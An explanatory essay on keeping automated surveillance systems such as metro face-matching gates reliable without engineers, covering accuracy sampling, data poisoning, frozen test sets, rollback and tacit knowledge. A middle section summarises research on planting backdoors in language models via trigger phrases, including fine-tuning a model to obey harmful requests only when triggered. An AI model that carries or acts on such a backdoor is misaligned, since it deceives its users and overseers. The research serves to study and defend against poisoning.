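The direct way to measure accuracy is to have people find the correct answers for a random sample of cases. Garg and colleagues call this prohibitively expensive, but the cost depends on what the system has to detect.

Suppose a model was 90% accurate when it went into service, and its owner wants to know if accuracy has fallen to 85%. The owner accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it has happened. The number of cases needed is

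*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.05]² ≈ 252

The factors 1.645 and 0.842 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and 80%. At five minutes a case, one person could do this work in about three days. The number of cases needed does not depend on how many passengers use the metro.

Rare errors require far more cases. Each row below shows an error rate that rises by half:

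| Error rate before | Error rate after | Cases needed | Hours of work at five minutes a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 250 | 21 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2,800 | 240 |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 28,600 | 2,400 |

The work in the last row would take about 15 full-time staff one month. Checking each of the forty stations separately would multiply every figure by 40, but without separate checks, a failure at one station could go unnoticed in the city's average.

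Finding out how many wanted people the gates miss is harder still. Detecting a fall in the share caught from 90% to 85% takes a sample of about 250 wanted people. The gates' own stops leave out everyone they let through, so the police would have to check passengers at random, some 250,000 of them if one in 1,000 is on the watchlist. It would take less work to add 250 officers' photographs to a test watchlist and send the officers through the gates. But officers who walk normally past a camera are easier to recognise than fugitives who hide their faces.

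None of this work requires an engineer. Software can draw the sample and do the arithmetic, and the people who check the answers need only a reliable way to find the truth, such as a fingerprint reader and access to the files. These checkers are easier to replace than engineers, and an official who knows nothing about software can test them by sending the same case to two offices. Engineers may still have to find and fix the cause of a decline, but a ruler can learn that accuracy has fallen without them.

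The checkers have to be honest and careful. If they make random mistakes on 3% of cases, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% looks like a fall from 87.6% to 82.9%, and detecting it takes about 330 cases instead of 250. A tendency to agree with the machine does more damage. If the checkers approve half of its wrong answers, the same fall looks like a fall from 95% to 92.5%, which takes about 540 cases to detect. If they always agree with the machine because contradicting it seems disloyal, they will report 100% accuracy however many cases they check.

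## Poisoning of self-updating systems by the people they target

The people a system watches can mislead it, as can the clerks who check its answers. For example, a metro gate that retrains on data from yesterday's passengers learns partly from people who want it to fail. Data poisoning is the deliberate planting of training data to damage or steer a model. Unlike model collapse, it involves an opponent who may respond to each change in the system.

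Evasion fools a model without changing it, as when a fugitive gets through one gate by hiding his face. But if the system retrains on its own labels, evasion can become poisoning. The gate records the failed match as "different people", and training on that record makes the model slightly worse at recognising him.

Some poisoning attacks lower overall accuracy, for example by filling the records with random labels. Others plant a backdoor, a flaw that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears, such as a phrase in a text or a pattern in an image. A drop in overall accuracy mostly harms the passengers, and checking a few hundred random cases would reveal a large drop. A backdoor hardly changes average accuracy, so the same check would probably miss it.

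### From Tay to 250 documents

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for 18- to 24-year-olds, on Twitter. It soon posted racist messages and denied the Holocaust, and the company deactivated it within 24 hours, according to the BBC's *Tay*. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". PCWorld reported that Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that users had told Tay to repeat phrases, which it then added to its vocabulary. If Tay only echoed them, nobody had poisoned its training, so the case shows how quickly hostile users exploit a system that accepts their input, but not how much their messages change a model.

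In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested poisoning under controlled conditions. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, and regarded a rise of 50 as clear damage.

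With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poison. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The extra clean text probably made no difference because the trigger never appears in it, so the model sees no other example of what should follow the trigger.

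Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an already trained model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 again hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests, and its scores on standard tests were nearly the same.

Producing gibberish is a simple flaw, however, and the researchers did not test whether it survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour, such as bypassing safeguards, which earlier studies found harder to plant.

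Users can also influence a model through their ratings of its answers, which some developers use for retraining. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated this with 7-billion-parameter models. One user's prompts and ratings could insert false facts, fake financial news or insecure coding habits that affected the answers everyone received. A few hundred interactions were enough, and general test scores held steady. But the training set had only 2,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned, which is a far larger share than one user would supply to a popular service. This difference matters little if the effect depends more on the number of poisoned ratings than on their share, as Souly and colleagues found for documents, but the experiment does not show whether it does.

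### How small a group can be

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) examines how many ordinary users must cooperate to steer a company's model by changing their own data, whereas backdoor research usually considers attacks by criminals or spies. In one strategy, users add a rare signal to their data along with the label they want the model to associate with it.

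Suppose a freelancing site trains a model on 30,000 résumés to tag people's skills, and three of the résumés contain an unusual symbol. If 30 other members add the symbol and the tag "database administrator" to their résumés, 30 of the 33 résumés with the symbol will have that tag. A model that follows the majority will give the tag to anyone who uses the symbol. If 3,000 résumés already contained the symbol, mostly with other tags, the 30 members would achieve nothing.

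Hardt and colleagues' theory implies that a group can reach a success rate of *S* against a program that always picks the most likely label if it makes up ξ/(1 − *S* + ξ) of the population, where ξ is the share of ordinary data that contains the signal. With ξ at one in 10,000 and *S* at 90%, this is about 0.1%, or 30 of the 30,000 résumés. The necessary size therefore depends mainly on how rare the signal is.

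The researchers tested the theory with over 2,000 training runs, using 25,000 real résumés for training. When group members could change both the text and the label of their résumés, they reliably controlled the model's output with less than 0.5% of the dataset, or fewer than 125 résumés. When they could change only the text, they needed about 10% of the résumés in the target category, or 1–5% of the whole dataset, to get the tag onto the model's list of predicted skills, and this did not reliably make it the top prediction.

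Replacing some of the labels with random ones made the text-only strategy much more effective, because the group's signal then competed with weaker evidence. A badly maintained system with many wrong labels could therefore be easier to steer. Training the model for longer also helped the group, so thorough retraining does not protect the system.

A group can also try to make a model ignore a feature, such as a sensitive demographic attribute. Members give their data the labels that the model would have chosen without that feature. This is harder to organise because members must pool their data to estimate those labels.

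### Campaigns in 2026

Organised groups have begun trying to poison AI systems, although their known targets are commercial models rather than police systems. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project launched in January 2026 that asks website owners to serve faulty data, including computer code with logic errors, to the programs that collect text for AI companies. A source told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies. Landymore notes that the companies may be able to filter the data out, and no measured effect on a model has emerged.

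A Reddit group called r/poison, created in January, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its growth shows that many people will join such an effort when they can do so anonymously and at little risk. Misinformation groups of this kind once led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries usually draw on pages retrieved at the time of the search, so the false report does not show that anyone changed a model's training.

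### Poisoning under surveillance

People living under a repressive government would find it harder to poison a system, partly because they control less of its training data. A résumé writer can supply both the text and its label, but a metro passenger supplies only her image, and an officer or the previous model supplies the label. This resembles the text-only experiment, which required far more participants. If the résumé figures carried over to a metro with 200,000 daily passengers, 0.5% would be 1,000 people and 5% would be 10,000. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) adds that the theory assumes the operator trains on the altered data, which users may not control.

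Complaints and tips give the public more control over the training data, because a report that a certain person did a certain thing includes its own label. But false reports can send the police to innocent people. If a ministry builds its software on a language model trained on web text, people abroad could also try to poison that text, at much less risk to themselves. They would still have to get their documents into the training set, which Anthropic describes as the main difficulty for attackers.

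Poor coordination can also weaken a group's effect. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, 2025) reports experiments in which members' errors in carrying out the plan could cut a group's success rate from 100% to just under 60%. A group twice as large with four times as much noise did worse than a smaller, better-coordinated one. Separate groups can also interfere with each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found cases where a group's success rate fell from nearly 100% to nearly 25% when a second group acted on the same model. Groups can plan for this to some extent, since *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds that each group can compute with only partial knowledge of the others. None of these studies involved people under surveillance. Police who read a group's messages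 or joined it could add noise on purpose.

Even a well-organised group needs members, and Hardt and colleagues use a simple economic model of the decision to join. A member bears a cost *c* and gains the group's success rate *S*, while a non-member gains a fraction γ of that benefit for free. Joining is worthwhile only if *S* exceeds *c*/(1 − γ). If non-members get half the benefit and joining costs 0.1, it is worthwhile once the group succeeds more than 20% of the time. If the risk of arrest raises the cost to 0.45, the threshold rises to 90%, and at a cost of 0.5 or more, joining is never worthwhile. The model does not rule out resistance, since people do protest against their own narrow interest, but it shows how punishment can stop a group from forming.

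The method also affects the risk of being identified. A rare signal lets a small group succeed, but once the police discover it, they can search the archive and list everyone who used it. A common signal hides its users better but requires many more people. Even in democracies, the law is uncertain. SoylentNews' *Is 'data poisoning' a new form of civil disobedience?*, a reposted article, notes that people who poison AI data might face criminal penalties under US or UK computer-misuse laws.

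Finally, participants may not be able to tell whether their efforts worked. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) examines Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that subtly alter photographs before people post them online, so that a face matcher trained on the altered pictures should fail on normal ones. Fawkes had more than 500,000 downloads, but users cannot check whether the protection works because they cannot inspect the matcher.

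The researchers tested the tools on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. A matcher trained on examples of the tools' output still recognised the people, and a detector identified altered pictures with near-perfect accuracy. An operator could also defeat the tools without knowing about them, by switching to a newer matcher. Fawkes, released in July 2020, failed against a matcher published the following March. Users cannot change a picture after someone has collected it, so it must fool every later matcher too. Faces change slowly enough that old pictures remain useful for a decade. A government that already holds identity photographs has a further advantage, because nobody can alter those.

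The operator acts last in poisoning, whereas Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that evasion favours the person being watched, because the operator commits to a model and people can then adapt to it. For people with little access and much to lose, evasion will often be more practical.

Residents can still see some of what a system does, such as where patrols go and which gates lock. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) points out that real groups lack some of the quantities that Hardt and colleagues' theory takes as known, and gives a method for predicting a group's effect from data its members pool. Under a repressive government, pooling that data would create a record of the members.

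### Defences and their cost

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker chooses the poisoned data first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. A self-maintaining system has this advantage only if its software inspects both effectively before the new model goes into service.

One defence is to accept data only from approved sources. For a police system, this would mean ignoring complaints, tips and perhaps whole districts that the regime distrusts. But excluding complaints would strengthen the feedback loop in predictive policing. Using fewer human annotators would also reduce the number of insiders who could plant bad labels, but it would leave fewer people who might notice them.

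A second defence is to discard outliers, the examples that look least like the rest. Suppose a filter removes the strangest 1% of the metro's 200,000 daily images. If 50 of those 2,000 images are poisoned, the filter also discards 1,950 genuine ones, including the first pictures from new cameras and others the system needs to follow drift. Poisoned examples that look ordinary, such as an unremarkable image with a false label, can still get through. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) examined four standard defences for models that learn from a stream of data. Each resisted rapid poisoning under some conditions and allowed it under others. In a more realistic setting, the attacker's success depended on how easy the learning problem was.

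A third defence is to update more slowly, which limits the effect of one bad batch of data. Suppose software estimates how many passengers normally use a station in the evening, so that it can alert police to unusual crowds. The old estimate is 1,000. Each month the software averages the old estimate with that month's records, giving the records a fixed weight. The table compares two weights when the new records show 2,000 passengers.

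| Weight on new records | Estimate after one false month | Estimate after a year of false records | Months to come within 100 of a genuine rise to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,500 | about 2,000 | 4 |
| 10% | 1,100 | about 1,720 | 22 |

The slower system resists a brief attack better, but it takes nearly two years to catch up with a real change. It only delays a patient attacker, because sustained false records eventually pull both estimates to 2,000. The software receives the same numbers whether the rise is false or genuine, so the weight alone cannot make it resist false rises and still follow genuine ones.

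Slowing a model's learning over time can also make it easier to poison. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018) tested attacks on four datasets with three ways of setting the learning rate, which controls how far each new example moves the model. Models whose learning rate fell quickly were more vulnerable. A plausible explanation is that early examples then have the most influence, so later clean examples can do little to undo the effect of poisoned ones.

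Fast updating gives attackers more chances to adjust their attack. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) describes an attacker who alters a stream of data to move a model towards a chosen target. Hardt and colleagues prove that a group can move even a complex model this way, step by step, if it can see the current model and change its data at every update, and if ordinary data does not push the model too strongly the other way. A watched population would rarely see the model, but a foreign intelligence service that had broken into the system might.

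The operator can also hold new data back for some months and check it for signs of tampering before training on it. This gives the operator the advantage of acting after the attackers, but leaves the model out of date in the meantime.

The remaining option is for people to verify a sample of new examples for training, or to keep a fixed set of verified cases for testing each version. Training on verified examples may weaken backdoors, as training on clean text did in Souly and colleagues' experiment. At five minutes a case, verifying 10,000 images a month would take about five full-time staff. A fixed test set costs less, but it will not reveal a backdoor unless it contains the trigger.

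Choosing how quickly a system should update is hardest for a regime during unrest. People cover their faces, change their routes and avoid their usual meeting places, so a system that updates slowly soon goes out of date. But more people also have a reason to poison the data, and a system that updates quickly would learn from the poisoned data.

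## Frozen reference sets and automatic rollback

Before a regime's engineers leave, they could build a safeguard that keeps working without them. It needs a reference set, which is a fixed collection of cases with answers verified by people, used to test every new version. It also needs rollback, the return of a system to an earlier version after a change goes wrong. In the metro, the safeguard could work like this:

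1. Clerks use fingerprints to verify 10,000 pairs of photographs, and the engineers store them where the training program cannot read them.
2. Each month the system retrains the face matcher and scores the new version on the 10,000 pairs. It discards any version that falls below a set threshold.
3. A version that passes goes to one of the forty stations, while the other 39 keep the old one. Engineers call this a canary release.
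4. Software compares crashes, delays and locked gates at that station with the figures elsewhere.
5. If the figures look normal, the new version spreads in stages. If not, the software reinstalls the last good version.

A canary release catches crashes within minutes, but other faults take longer to appear. A station with 5,000 passengers a day has about 300 an hour. If the new matcher wrongly locks out one passenger in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, an hour's trial will probably include no wrong lockouts. Over a week, the station would have about 35 wrong lockouts instead of three or four. A matcher that misses more wanted people locks fewer gates, which could look as if fewer wanted people had passed through that week.

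### Which version to compare with

The threshold in step 2 can be relative to the previous version or to the original one. Suppose the original matcher scores 95%, each retraining lowers the score by half a point, and the rule allows a drop of up to half a point.

| Updates proposed | Score if the rule uses the previous version | Score if the rule uses the original version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 94.5% |
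| 2 | 94% | 94.5% |
| 10 | 90% | 94.5% |
| 40 | 75% | 94.5% |

Comparing each update with the previous version lets every update pass, and the matcher loses 20 points. If the rule compares updates with the original version instead, the second update fails and the decline stops there.

Drug regulators call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the problem for diagnostic software that updates itself under rules fixed in advance, in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. In one simulation, the developer's proposed updates slowly got worse. In another, they improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table gives the share of healthy patients that the final version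 correctly cleared.

| Approval rule | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals improve, then go down and up |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.7% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the previous version | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every version approved so far | 78.1% | 79.9% |

Comparing each proposal with the original version prevented the slide in the first simulation but did worse in the second, where it allowed the software to lose most of its gain after improving well beyond the original. Comparing each proposal with every approved version worked well in both.

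Feng and colleagues found that that rule cannot control errors indefinitely without also blocking many good updates. They suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. Their simulations also used new patients with known outcomes in every round, which a system without people would not have.

### The world moves away from the set

A frozen set measures performance on the world as it was when people verified the answers. Suppose that each year a tenth of the metro traffic the set still represents changes to something it does not cover, such as images from new cameras. After seven years, the set represents about 48% of the traffic. If the matcher is still right on 95% of the cases the set represents but only 70% of the others, its accuracy on current traffic is about 82%, while it still scores 95% on the set.

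The frozen set can also block a retrained version that would fix the problem. Suppose retraining produces a version that is right on 94% of the familiar cases and 80% of the new ones. True accuracy would rise to about 87%, but the score on the set would fall by a full point, so the half-point rule would reject the better version.

Comparing versions on recent data instead of a frozen set does not fully solve this. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that existing statistical protections against bio-creep assume that the data distribution stays the same. Feng and colleagues simulated a world in which the better of two versions kept changing. The rule that compared each proposal with every approved version ended at 63%, whereas keeping the first version would have given 77%. Averaged over the whole run, the gap was only about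 two points.

It is hard to replace a reference set with a new one of equal difficulty. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to build new test sets that matched ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (a collection of small pictures in ten categories), using the same image sources and the original labelling instructions. Every model scored lower on the new sets, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The researchers think the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, scores almost exactly matched those on the original ImageNet set.

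If a ministry replaced its reference set, the matcher's score could therefore drop ten points overnight with no change in the matcher. An automatic rule with a fixed threshold would then reject every new version. To avoid this, someone has to score the current version on both sets and adjust the threshold.

### Repeated tests use up the set

As with hidden tests for code repairs, each test of a new version reveals a little about the answers in the reference set. Suppose the set has 10,000 yes-or-no cases and the program has found nothing useful, so its accuracy on new cases is 50%. It submits models that guess at random and learns only whether each one scored above 50%. It then reverses the answers of those that scored below 50% and combines all the models by majority vote.

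| Random models tested | Typical score of the best single model | Score of the majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51% | 53% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 60% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 52% | 79% | 50% |

Picking the single best model does little harm, because the part of its score that comes from luck rises very slowly with the number of models tried. Combining the results is much worse, because the false gain grows roughly with the square root of the number of tests, so four times as many tests double it. A retraining program does something similar by accident if its search keeps every change that raises the score and drops the rest.

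Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how reusing a held-out set can inflate a classifier's score in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated random data with 10,000 measurements per case and random labels, so no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new data. Using a common way of building a classifier, they chose 500 measurements that seemed to track the labels in both the training data and a held-out set of 10,000 cases. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set.

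They also designed a remedy called Thresholdout, which controls the developer's access to the held-out set. If a model's scores on the training data and the held-out set are close, Thresholdout reports only that. If they differ, it reports the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops giving results. Developers can safely run a very large number of tests, provided few of them reduce the budget. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false gain.

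An unattended system could run Thresholdout but would struggle to enforce a half-point rule with it. In the experiment, Thresholdout ignored gaps of up to about four points. Precision improves only with the square root of the number of cases, so lowering that limit to half a point would take about 64 times as many cases, or 640,000 instead of 10,000. A system that trains on its own labels might also exhaust the budget quickly, since wrong labels would make its training scores differ from its scores on verified cases.

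Evidence from real test sets is more encouraging. Researchers had tuned models against CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost ten years when Recht and colleagues built new versions of both test sets. Newer models lost less accuracy on the new versions than older ones did. This suggests that reuse had not inflated the scores, because inflation should have been greatest for the newest models, which came after the most tuning. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old ImageNet set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one (1.7 for CIFAR-10).

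Reuse therefore did much less harm in practice than the random-label experiment might suggest, probably because the researchers were finding real improvements. The same may not be true of a program that tests thousands of variants a night against the same 10,000 cases, especially once real improvements become hard to find.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two versions with the same score on the reference set can behave differently in use. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the standard test. Chance details, such as the network's random starting weights, then determine which of these models it produces.

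In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained groups of models that differed only in random choices made during training. Ten of the models, trained to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, performed about equally on the standard test, but their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two of them gave similarly reliable probabilities for the familiar cameras but clearly differed in reliability for the new one.

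In another experiment, pairs of image classifiers trained identically on ImageNet disagreed on about 25% of ordinary test images and 51% of images from a deliberately varied collection with the same categories. For larger models trained on far more data, the rates were 9% and 25%. Ten models that classified skin conditions also varied in accuracy on one skin type by more than chance seemed to explain, though the researchers call that result exploratory.

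Retraining a self-maintaining system from scratch therefore involves some luck. Each month's matcher could score 95% on the reference set, yet one might work with fog on the camera lens and the next might not. These experiments show variation between versions, not steady decay, so performance in the field could improve as easily as it could worsen.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend explicit tests of every behaviour that matters, such as separate scores for each camera type. These tests work for conditions that someone has thought of and collected cases for. A canary release can help catch problems in other conditions, but only if those conditions occur at the trial station. A trial at an underground station, for example, will not reveal a problem with fog.

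### Failures in the safety machinery

Two large outages began in software meant to keep companies' systems safe or available. Both show what can go wrong when automation approves and carries out changes, though no AI model caused either one.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to its Falcon software, which watches Windows computers for attacks. The update crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reported that these were fewer than 1% of the world's Windows devices but included machines at airlines and hospitals.

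CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a definitions file and the software on customers' computers. The file specified that one type of rule for recognising suspicious activity could use 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. Earlier rules of this type accepted any value for the 21st, so the software never had to look it up. One of the rules in the update required a particular value, so the software tried to read an item that did not exist. Because the software runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

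An automatic validator had checked the update before release, but it also assumed 21 inputs. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because all 12 cases in a fixed automated test set accepted any value in the 21st position. Several earlier updates of this type had also worked without problems. The 12 cases were in effect a small frozen reference set, and they stopped being representative as soon as someone wrote a new kind of rule.

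CrowdStrike had not released these updates in stages. Every affected computer received the file in the 78 minutes before the company withdrew it. Withdrawing the file stopped the spread but did not repair the computers that had already crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), about 97% of the usual number of Windows machines were back online by 24 July and 99% by 29 July. The company has since added staged release and a check that prevents the software from reading past the end of the list.

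The other outage began late on 19 October 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a fault in the automation that maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other services depend on. One program regularly writes a new plan listing the addresses to use. Three copies of another program apply the plans independently, so that the system can keep working if one copy fails. Before starting, each copy checks that its plan is newer than the last one applied.

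That night, one copy ran unusually slowly. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, another copy had already applied a much newer plan, which the slow copy overwrote with its old one. The faster copy then deleted outdated plans, including the one the slow copy had just applied. The deletion left DynamoDB's main address pointing to no servers and prevented every copy from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

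AWS engineers identified the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the outage continued. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its connection to many of them. It tried to reconnect to so many at once that the attempts timed out and it made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this, so the engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted selected machines.

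Automatic health checks then marked working machines as faulty because the machines' network settings had not arrived yet, and a failover mechanism took capacity out of service. Engineers switched the mechanism off at 9:36 a.m., and the disruption ended that afternoon. AWS disabled the address automation worldwide until it could fix the fault.

AI agents might now repair an empty address record faster than people did in 2025. The reconnection failure would be harder for them to fix, because it had no existing procedure. The agents would also need to run somewhere the outage had not reached. AWS's engineers had to restore some internal tools before they could continue the recovery.

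### What rollback cannot undo

Rollback restores an earlier version of the software but does not undo everything the faulty version did. If a faulty clean-up program deletes the only copy of the fingerprint archive, reinstalling yesterday's program will not bring the archive back. Backups help if they are recent and the program could not delete them as well. A passenger stopped at a gate by mistake can still be let through, but rollback cannot undo a beating in custody or a shot fired by a drone.

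Restoring the old matcher does not remove the labels that the faulty one added to the training data, so the next retraining can bring the same errors back. A bad matcher that runs for 30 days in the metro labels about six million images. The system can remove those labels if it recorded which version produced each one, but it also has to know when the errors began. With silent decay, every version in the log has passed its tests, so there is no obvious last good version to restore.

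An old version may no longer fit the systems around it. In the patrol example, engineers raised the scheduler's threshold from 80 to 95 to suit a new matcher. If they restored only the old matcher, its scores for wanted people would be too low for the scheduler to send a car. Restoring both programs solves that problem, but an old version may still be unable to read images from new cameras, or may reopen a security hole that attackers have since learned to use.

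### How long a stock of human judgement lasts

Verifying the 10,000 cases would take about five people one month, a small expense for a ministry. The safeguard can stop repeated retraining from eroding whatever the set measures. The set could test for forgotten abilities as well as face matching, for instance by including orders that a drone must refuse. If no new version passes, the system keeps the old one, whose performance then declines only as fast as the world changes.

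How fast that happens depends on the task. If 10% of the familiar cases change each year, the set covers half of the traffic after six or seven years, compared with two years if 30% change. These rates are invented, and decline can also be abrupt. Some of Vela and colleagues' forecasting models, which nobody retrained, failed after a year or more of good performance. Feng and colleagues suggest expert reviews every couple of years, which is a reasonable starting point, though they were writing about medical software and did not measure how long a set stays useful.

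A regime could have 100,000 cases verified before the engineers leave, seal them in ten batches, and open one batch each year. This would limit the harm from repeated testing, because the training program would never have been scored on the new cases. The cases would still become outdated, since the images in all ten batches would come from older cameras and show people when they were younger.

Only new cases can solve that, and most of the work does not require engineers. If a tenth of the traffic changes each year, 1,000 of the 10,000 cases would need replacing annually, which would take one clerk with a fingerprint reader about two weeks. The clerk would have to pick passengers at random, including people the gates let through. Recht and colleagues used similar labour, with two graduate students labelling their new CIFAR-10 images and online workers paid by the task labelling the ImageNet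 ones.

Other parts of renewing the reference set take more skill. Someone has to notice that foggy platforms need their own test cases, adjust the threshold when the set changes, and decide whether a rejected update was worse than the current version or the set was out of date. A clerk with new photographs cannot fix a fault in the rollback software or in the validator, where the fault at CrowdStrike lay.

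## What is lost when the engineers leave

An engineer who has looked after the metro gates for years can often tell whether a rejected update was bad or the reference set was out of date, though she might struggle to explain how she knows. This is tacit knowledge, which skilled people can use but cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* contrasts it with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and pass on in documents or computer files. When the engineers are dismissed, their tacit knowledge is lost even if the documents are kept.

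### What a program's builders know

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program handles some part of the world. He called this understanding a theory. Someone who has it can say what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, justify why it is written that way, and see how best to fit in a new requirement. Naur regarded the code and its documentation as secondary because he thought they could never contain the whole theory.

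One of Peter Naur's examples was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Group A had built a compiler for one programming language, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger one. Group B received the annotated code, written discussions of the design, and personal advice from group A, but several of its main proposals ignored features the compiler already had and relied on patches that would have ruined its simple structure. Members of group A spotted this at once and suggested simpler solutions. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but piecemeal additions had made it ineffective.

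Suppose the gate software ignores all watchlist matches at one station between 2 and 4 a.m. The engineer who wrote this rule knows that repair crews in welding masks pass through during those hours and were setting off false matches, and that the rule should be removed when the tunnel work ends. She wrote no note because she expected to remove it herself. After she leaves, her successors can find the rule in the code, but they have to guess why it is there and whether it is safe to remove.

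Naur described a program as dead once the team that understands it has broken up. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results, so its users may notice nothing until they need a change that nobody can make intelligently. He held that new programmers can acquire this understanding, which he called the program's theory, only by working closely with people who already have it, and that reviving it from documents alone is "strictly impossible". In that case, he advised discarding the code and letting a new team solve the problem afresh, at no higher cost. Naur drew on his own experience and that of people he knew, so his cases do not show how often programs decline in this way.

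### Why emergency engineers lose their skill

A ruler might keep a few engineers on call for emergencies and let software do everything else. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why this can fail. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, where a machine controls the process and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. Designers may automate because they consider operators unreliable, but designers make errors too, and they leave operators the tasks they did not know how to automate.

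Automation also removes the practice that would prepare operators for those tasks. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing above and below the target. After years of only watching a machine run the process, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. He will also take over only when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

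Suppose ten engineers used to make the metro's 50 repairs a week, or 260 each a year. If AI now handles all but one repair in 100, each engineer makes two or three a year, all of them too hard for the AI. If the AI improves until it fails on only one in 1,000, each engineer makes about one repair every four years, and so is even less prepared for the repairs the AI can't make.

Supervising the AI does not replace that practice. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not stay alert for rare events for more than about half an hour, so an alarm has to detect them, and someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is out of control, much as retraining on miscoloured images would hide the metro's camera bug.

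In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. She suggested a short period of manual control in each shift or practice on simulators, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in.

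Bainbridge's paper is mostly an argument, supported by studies of pilots and plant operators. *AI and the ironies of automation*, by the blogger ufried, applies it to office workers who monitor AI agents, but offers reasoning rather than measurements. There is still little evidence from work with AI. In a 2025 study of colonoscopies, after doctors became used to working with AI, they detected growths less often without it. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. In a randomised experiment that Anthropic published in 2026, programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, and those with an AI assistant did worse on a test of what they had learned. That result is more relevant to Bainbridge's later generations, who never acquire the skill, than to experts who lose it, and a short exercise cannot show what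 happens over a career.

### Copying the atomic bomb

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense be "uninvented". Anyone who later tried to build them would have to partly reinvent them, because documents alone would not be enough to copy them.

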